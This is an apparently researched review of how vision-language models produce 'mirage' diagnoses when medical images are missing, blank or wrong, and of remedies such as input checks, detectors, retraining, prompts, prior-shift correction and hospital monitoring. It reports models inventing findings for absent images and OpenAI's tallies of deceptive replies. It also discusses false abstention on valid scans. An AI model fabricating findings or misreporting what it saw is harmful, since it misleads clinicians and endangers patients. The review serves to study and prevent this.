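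Before training, larger models did better mainly on black images. After training, all three models still produced mirages for about a quarter of the wrong images from the same field, so a larger model did not solve the hardest case. The larger models falsely abstained less often, but the smallest model's runs varied so much that a single run at each size is weak evidence of a trend.

### Would a better case mix do instead?

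If a model leans toward disease by default because its training data does, an alternative is to rebalance the data. Several recent projects do this for medical reports, but they don't all shift the balance in the same direction. *SemEnrich* (2026) is based on the observation that doctors focus on abnormal findings in radiology reports and tend to leave out normal ones. It groups the sentences in the training reports by meaning, marks each group as normal or abnormal, and uses the groups to enrich the reports.

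*Med3D-R1* (2026) deals with the opposite problem. Its CT reports describe every region of the body in a fixed order, so there are 1.22 normal sentences for every abnormal one, and models tend to repeat normal phrases and miss abnormalities. The method therefore gives words in abnormal sentences more weight in the loss. *SURE-Med* (2025) likewise gives more weight to under-represented disease terms in chest X-ray reports.

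Suppose a model has to guess, without any evidence, whether the next sentence of one of these CT reports is abnormal. Based on the raw data, its best estimate of the probability is 1/2.22, or 45%. If the developer doubles the weight of abnormal sentences, the estimate rises to 2/3.22, or 62%. A change meant to help a model notice disease on a real scan could therefore make it more likely to invent disease when the scan is missing. Adding normal sentences would have the opposite effect.

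Neither change teaches the model to abstain. In the collection where 60% of cases have a disease, the guess that minimizes the loss without evidence is 60% disease, 40% healthy and 0% "the scan is missing", because no training example has that last answer. Rebalancing the collection to match a clinic where 5% of patients are sick changes the guess to 5%, 95% and 0%. If 1,000 scans from that clinic failed to arrive and the model picked its answers in those proportions, it would still produce 1,000 reports. It would miss about 48 of the 50 sick patients and give about 48 healthy patients a false alarm.

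A real model may already decline to answer sometimes because of earlier training. Rebalancing would not necessarily remove that habit, but it would not strengthen it, and the result for valid examples alone suggests that more fine-tuning on answered questions can nearly eliminate it. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the effect of rebalancing directly by varying the share of sick patients, so this part of the argument rests on the arithmetic.

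Rebalancing is still worthwhile because a skewed prior distorts how a model reads the scans it does receive, and training the model to decline doesn't correct that. The skewed prior also affects the mirages that remain after training. A developer who wants good answers both with and without a scan needs examples of missing evidence, as well as a case mix, or a later correction, that suits the patients who will use the system.

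### What OpenAI has tried

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that lacked something essential, such as network access. Others required a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. For a third group, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests; its example is a question about an unavailable image.

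This resembles the trivia experiments in which models learned to abstain once abstaining earned more than a wrong answer. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with every image removed. OpenAI classified 9% of the model's replies as deceptive, compared with 87% for its earlier reasoning model, o3.

GPT-5 had less encouraging results in other tests. It was among the models whose mirage rates averaged over 60% in the test by Asadi and colleagues, and it answered medical exam questions without their images more readily than GPT-4o did. The settings differed, so these results do not contradict OpenAI's figure, but they show that GPT-5's success on one set of missing charts did not carry over to every missing image.

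The improvement did not last on OpenAI's own test either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the charts test, this time counting how often the model attempted an answer.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to report a missing image. GPT-5.2 followed the required format instead of reporting the problem. The same conflict might help explain GPT-5's results on the medical exam questions, where the prompt allowed only an answer option. But the rate also rose by 20 percentage points under the lenient format, so strict instructions cannot be the whole cause.

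Over the same period, the share of replies in ordinary use that OpenAI's monitors flagged as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore improve on a general measure of honesty while getting worse at handling missing images, and a developer who relied on the general measure would not notice the decline.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reran its deception tests and added one for requesting unnecessary confirmations. The new test is a useful counterpart to the missing-image test, because a model that learns to stop and ask may do so even when it has everything it needs.

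OpenAI's training on missing inputs might also explain why GPT-6 Astra withheld answers far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when Han and colleagues tested them with scientific images removed. But the cause could be any other change between the two models.

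## What can be corrected in a system already in use?

A hospital usually cannot retrain a model it buys, but it controls what the model receives and what happens to the model's reply. Ordinary software can prevent nearly all answers about images that never arrived. Wrong images that resemble the right one are much harder to stop, and most remedies tested on them also reject many good images.

### Checks before the model runs

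The software that sends a request can count the images in it. It should do this just before sending, because an image can be lost at any earlier step. Asadi and colleagues mention failed uploads, images left out by the software that connects two programs, and images dropped inside a larger workflow of AI agents. If the request includes a line such as "Number of attachments: 1", the number should come from this count, because a false number makes mirages more common.

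The next check is whether the file opens and contains a picture. *Detect Before You Leap* uses three measurements of the pixels: how much the brightness varies over the whole image, how unevenly that variation is spread among small patches, and how closely the image resembles random noise. These caught nearly all the blank images in its tests, though those images were completely black and so easy to catch.

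Software can also check whether an image belongs to the right patient. Hospital scans usually come in a format called DICOM, which stores the patient's identifier and the type of examination with the image. Software can compare these with the request to catch a chest film from another patient, which a model may have no way to recognize as the wrong one. The check fails if someone filed the scan under the wrong name, and it doesn't work for phone photographs, which lack this information.

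If a check fails, the software can ask for the image again without calling the model. Some products still need to reply, for example because the user also asked a general question. A rule can then keep the diagnosis field empty whenever there is no valid image.

The software should fill in the "image present" field from its own count of the files, because the rule must not depend on the model's report that it has an image. Vohra suggests forcing the diagnosis to be blank when the model enters "false" in this field, but this would have blocked nothing in Vohra's own experiment, because no diagnosis came with a "false". The same model produced both the diagnosis and the field's value, and its prompt had stated that an image was attached.

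Vohra's form also had fields for alternative diagnoses, key findings and a confidence score. Emptying only the main diagnosis could leave "melanoma" listed as an alternative, so the rule should empty every field that describes the patient's image.

### Comparing the image with the question

A file can pass all these checks and still show the wrong thing. In June 2026, *Detect Before You Leap* introduced TC-LIA (text-conditioned layer-wise internal alignment), a detector for this problem. It uses CLIP, a type of model that turns a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers. The lists are more similar when the picture and sentence match better.

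TC-LIA works in four steps:

1. CLIP divides the image into small patches and processes them through a series of layers. After each layer, TC-LIA measures how similar every patch is to the question and averages the ten highest values.
2. It averages these values over the later half of the layers to get a late score, and over the earlier half to get an early score. The gain is the late score minus the early one, and the slope measures the trend across all the layers.
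3. It adds up 50% of the similarity between the whole image and the question, 25% of the late score, 15% of the gain and 10% of the slope.
4. If the total is above a threshold, the image goes to the model. Otherwise the user gets a refusal.

The reasoning is that parts of the right image should come to match the question more closely in the later layers. An unrelated image may generally resemble the question in every layer, and subtracting the early score removes some of that resemblance.

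The researchers tested the detector, TC-LIA, on 19,004 pairs of questions and images from ten fields. Equal shares of the pairs had the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, and a black image. TC-LIA correctly sorted 83.5% of the pairs into related, unrelated and blank, with a mirage rate of 7.5%. Without it, 14 models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

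These rates are shares of all the pairs, including those with the right image, so a model that answered everything would have a rate of 75%. TC-LIA let through 10% of the invalid images, while the models answered between 76% and 100% of them.

TC-LIA rejected many valid images. It got 16.5% of the pairs wrong, and the invalid images it let through account for 7.5 points of that. Because it rarely missed a blank image, most of the other 9 points must be valid images that it rejected. Valid images are a quarter of the total, so it may have rejected as many as 36% of them. In a clinic that sends 10,000 questions, 1% of them with an invalid image, a detector with these error rates would stop about 90 invalid images and reject up to 3,600 valid ones. A lower threshold would reject fewer valid images but let more mirages through.

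TC-LIA also fails on the hardest kind of wrong image. When the wrong images were chest films from ReXVQA, the large set of chest X-ray questions, TC-LIA scored a randomly chosen right image above a randomly chosen wrong one 49.7% of the time, where 50% is chance.

Tracking the layers seems to add little. A classifier that used only the similarity between the whole image and the question had an accuracy of 82.1% and a mirage rate of 7.7%, almost the same as the full method. With SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, the same comparison did better than TC-LIA. With the check for blank images included, it ranked a correct image above an invalid one 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for TC-LIA.

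The researchers also combined TC-LIA with the answering model's own judgement of whether the image fitted the question. Used alone, that judgement varied widely in quality between models. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 87.8% of the pairs correctly, but BLIP2, a much smaller model, labelled every pair as related. The combined detector reached accuracies of 84.5% to 88.4%, with mirage rates of 5.9% to 7.2%. But when the researchers recomputed the GPT-5.4 version with the settings they released, its mirage rate was 13.6% instead of 6.8%, so it is unclear how much the combination improves on TC-LIA alone.

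The detector's pixel checks and comparison took about 0.17 seconds, while the model took 2.7 seconds to answer. But the detector tests only whether the image suits the question. A bowel picture with its polyp erased would probably pass, because it still shows a bowel.

### Detectors and instructions compared with retraining

Ahmed and colleagues compared their retraining method, TIDE, with eight published detectors and two prompts on the same 500 questions. The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The SigLIP detector uses the simple comparison described above, and the hidden-state probe reads the model's internal activity.

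| Method | Mirages on invalid images | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Retraining | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the image does not fit | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Instruction to judge the image first, then answer | 0.8% | 71.4% |

Judging by these two columns, the SigLIP detector is at least as good as retraining, and a hospital can add it to a model it cannot change. Retraining does better on questions about valid images. The original model got 55.2% of these right, the retrained model 45.4%, and the versions with detectors 38.4% and 40.2%. Retraining can improve a model's answers, while a detector can only discard them. (The accuracy figures for TIDE in the previous section came from a different judge.)

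Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a favourable case for detectors because it had the lowest mirage rate of the models before retraining. When a detector misses an invalid image, the image reaches the original model, and most of the other models are more likely to invent an answer. Ahmed and colleagues put the SigLIP detector in front of each model and set it to refuse as many valid images as the retrained version did. Retraining gave clearly fewer mirages in nine of the 13 versions they could compare, and the detector did in one.

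In a clinic where nearly every image is valid, all these methods would refuse many valid images for each mirage they prevented. If 1% of 10,000 questions had an invalid image, split evenly among black images and the two kinds of wrong image, the SigLIP detector would prevent about 39 mirages and refuse about 2,400 more valid images than the original model, or about 62 for each mirage prevented. Ordinary file checks would catch the black images and refuse hardly any valid ones. A detector therefore makes more sense where users often send the wrong picture, as in a public app, than where hospital software has already matched the scan to the patient.

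Developers who run a model on their own computers can also adjust how readily it declines to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues made one retrained model less likely to begin a refusal, false abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. The adjustment needs no further training, but many commercial services do not offer it.

### Asking for a description first

Prompts are easy to change. The describe-first prompt from Wang and colleagues raised MedGemma-4B's abstention rate on covered lesions from 12% to 72%. It also improved the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it did not work just by making the model refuse more. The model's attention to the image during generation rose by 30% to 40%.

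A prompt that asks the model to describe the image before diagnosing requires an image to describe. The 200-seed test of Gemini 3 Pro also asked for a description before the final diagnosis, and the model described images that did not exist. So such a prompt doesn't replace checking that the image arrived.

This prompt may not be harmless with other models. A similar instruction, to judge the image first, made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse 71.4% of valid images. Before adopting such a prompt, developers should measure how often it makes their model wrongly abstain on pictures from their own product.

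Wang and colleagues also made MedGemma less likely to mistake other diseases for basal cell carcinoma in photographs by adding a short description of each disease's appearance to the list of possible answers. In a test covering 20 skin conditions, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 24.0%. Adding the same amount of general text about skin left accuracy at 16.7%, and attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered it to 12.7%, so the improvement came from the content of the descriptions.

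For a stronger remedy, Wang and colleagues used eight labelled pictures of each condition to train a simple classifier on the output of MedGemma's image encoder. The classifier chose the five most likely diseases, and MedGemma picked one of them. On the same collection, this method was 37.8% accurate, slightly below the classifier's 38.4% on its own. On four other collections, the two together did better than the classifier alone. The shortlist contains only diseases, so the method would still need a separate way to abstain when no lesion is visible.

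### Comparing the answer with an image-free answer

Another approach is to ask the model the same question without the image while the system is running. If the answer stays the same, it may not depend on the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend this check for systems in which one program coordinates several models, and cite a companion study of heart tests.

That study, *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), presents a system that interprets electrocardiograms, heart ultrasound and heart MRI. It has a small specialist model for each test and a coordinating program that combines their answers. The study's code page, from the Stanford group AshleyLab (*MARCUS*, 2026), lists three steps in the check. The coordinating program asks a specialist model each question in three different wordings and compares the answers. It then asks the question without the image. Finally, it calculates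 a confidence score from how well the three answers agree and how far they differ from the answer given without the image. If the score is low, the system refuses to answer or gives a warning.

MARCUS has a reported mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. But the *MARCUS Evaluation Framework*, the project's guide to its tests, counts a mirage only when the model reports an abnormal finding both with and without the image and the patient does not have it. An invented "normal" does not count. The guide also describes the 0% rate as achieved "by design", because the system suppresses answers that are similar with and without the image. The score therefore shows that the filter works as intended, but it does not measure other kinds of mirage.

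A correct answer can also match the one the model gives without an image. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease and a model reads every scan perfectly. If its default without a scan is "normal", a rule that suppressed every matching answer would discard all its correct readings of healthy patients, which are 95% of its readings. If its default is the disease, the rule would discard the diagnosis of every sick patient. The second error is worse, and auditing the model's default would reveal it in advance.

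The comparison works better with probabilities than with single answers. If a scan raises the model's probability of "normal" from 95% to 99.5%, the answer stays the same, but the odds rise more than tenfold, from 19 to 1 to 199 to 1. A system could treat such a change as a sign that the scan influenced the model's answer, though not as proof that the model read it correctly.

Checking whether reworded questions get the same answer is weaker still. In *Detect Before You Leap*, agreement across four rewordings scored 55.0% at distinguishing right images from wrong ones, where chance is 50%. A model with a strong default answer will repeat it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with melanoma, so agreement between its answers can be falsely reassuring.

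*ECG Mirage* (2026) compares predictions from a patient's written record when it is paired with the patient's own electrocardiogram, with one from a patient who had a different outcome, and with none. A model may do better with an electrocardiogram than without one, yet do just as well with the wrong patient's. Comparing only the answers with and without the image would miss this, so a thorough check also needs a swapped image. Even then, the difference in performance between the right image and the wrong one can grow only because the model got worse with the wrong one.

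Each check adds to the cost of running the system. MARCUS makes at least four model calls per question, while an ordinary system makes one. That may be acceptable for a few urgent scans a day, but it is harder to justify for a busy public app.

### Correcting for the clinic's patients

None of these checks removes a skewed prior, which also distorts a model's answers about images it does receive. If a system outputs probabilities, developers can correct them for prior shift, which is a difference between how common each answer is in training and in use. This correction doesn't require retraining.

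Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the system gives to answer *y* for image *x*. Let π_train(*y*) be the share of that answer in training and π_use(*y*) its share among the patients in the clinic. The corrected probability is

*p*′(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*y*) / Σ *p*(*k* | *x*) · *w*(*k*), where *w*(*y*) = π_use(*y*) / π_train(*y*)

and the sum runs over all the possible answers *k*. Each answer gains or loses weight according to how much more or less common it is in the clinic, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

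In the example from the start, a disease made up 60% of the training cases and 5% of the clinic's patients. The weight for disease is 0.05/0.60 = 0.083, and the weight for no disease is 0.95/0.40 = 2.375. The system had given a patient with a suspicious finding about a 94% probability of having the disease.

- Disease: 0.9375 × 0.083 = 0.078.
- No disease: 0.0625 × 2.375 = 0.148.
- Corrected probability of disease: 0.078/(0.078 + 0.148) = about 34%.

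Bayes' rule gives this result for the clinic. Because there are only two possible answers, the correction amounts to dividing the odds of disease by 28.5. A clinic that can change only the alarm threshold can get the same effect by raising it. To trigger an alarm at a true probability of 50%, it would set the threshold on the uncorrected output to about 97%.

The correction makes several assumptions:

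- *The probabilities are accurate for the training mix.* Of the training-like cases that get 94%, about 94% must have the disease.
- *The developer knows both sets of shares.* If the disease affected 10% of the clinic's patients instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 53%, not 34%.
- *The share in the training files is the one the model absorbed.* Giving extra weight to abnormal cases during training changes it, and a model may learn its prior mainly from the cases it finds hard.
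- *Sick patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones.* Only their proportions may differ.

A spectrum effect violates the last assumption. In the earlier example of a test used at both a hospital and a clinic, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 5.4 at the hospital and 12.3 at the clinic. A system that learned from hospital patients, 60% of whom had the disease, would give a probability of 89% after a positive result. The correction would lower this to 22% for a clinic where 5% have the disease, but the true figure there is 39%. After a negative result, the corrected probability would be 0.9% and the true one 2.2%. The correction would improve on the raw output but still underestimate the probability of disease in the clinic's patients. The developer would need cases from the clinic to fix this.

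The correction can't be applied to many chatbots, because they write a diagnosis such as "melanoma" without giving a probability to put into the formula. Asking for a percentage may not help, since the two open models that Gao and colleagues tested on hospital records gave percentages that hardly distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. The correction is better suited to image classifiers whose probabilities a developer has checked against confirmed diagnoses.

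The correction also cannot replace a missing image. With no evidence, an ideal system in the example would output its prior of 60%, which the correction would change to 5%. That figure is right for the clinic as a whole, but it is the same for every patient, so the file checks have to come before the correction.

### Monitoring

A fix that works when it is installed may stop working after an update. For example, GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's test with missing charts, and a hospital that had tested only the older version would not have known.

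The hospital or developer should keep a running count of at least these rates:

- requests that fail each file check, by cause
- diagnoses in replies to requests without a valid image
- refusals of valid images, from a sample that people have reviewed
- each diagnosis as a share of the replies about valid images, compared with confirmed diagnoses in the same clinic
- replies whose text mentions a missing image while another field names a disease

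The counts should be available by age, sex and race, because a default can affect only some patients. A sudden rise in one diagnosis is a reason to investigate, since the cause may be the patients, the scanner or the model.

Live mirages will be too rare to track this way. If 100 of 10,000 requests a month lack a valid image and the file checks catch 95 of them, only five reach the model. The hospital therefore needs to run its own tests by sending requests with missing, blank and wrong images through a copy of the system that cannot write to real patient records. Asadi and colleagues also recommend routinely testing models with each kind of input removed.

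These planted tests should go to the model directly as well as through the file checks. Otherwise, a change in the model would go unnoticed until the checks failed. If 300 planted requests produce no mirages, the true rate for that kind of request is probably below 1%.

The full audit should run again after any change to the model, the prompt, the output form or the software that handles images, and when the system moves to a clinic with different patients. A commercial model can change without the hospital doing anything, so the audit also needs a regular schedule. A shorter set of planted tests could run every week.

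The hospital should decide in advance what will make it switch the system off. If even one invented diagnosis gets into a patient's record, the empty-field rule has failed, and that should be enough for the hospital to block the route by which the diagnosis got there. Staff would then have to look for earlier cases and have a person read the affected scans.

The limit for the planted tests can allow for chance. If the audit found mirages in 2% of planted requests, a batch of 200 should produce about four. Ten or more would occur less than 1% of the time if the rate were still 2%. A hospital could withdraw the model at ten and return to the last version that passed, if the supplier still offers it, or have doctors read the scans without a model.

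Limiting refusals is just as important. If a system rejects a third of good scans, staff may learn to override its warnings, including the correct ones.
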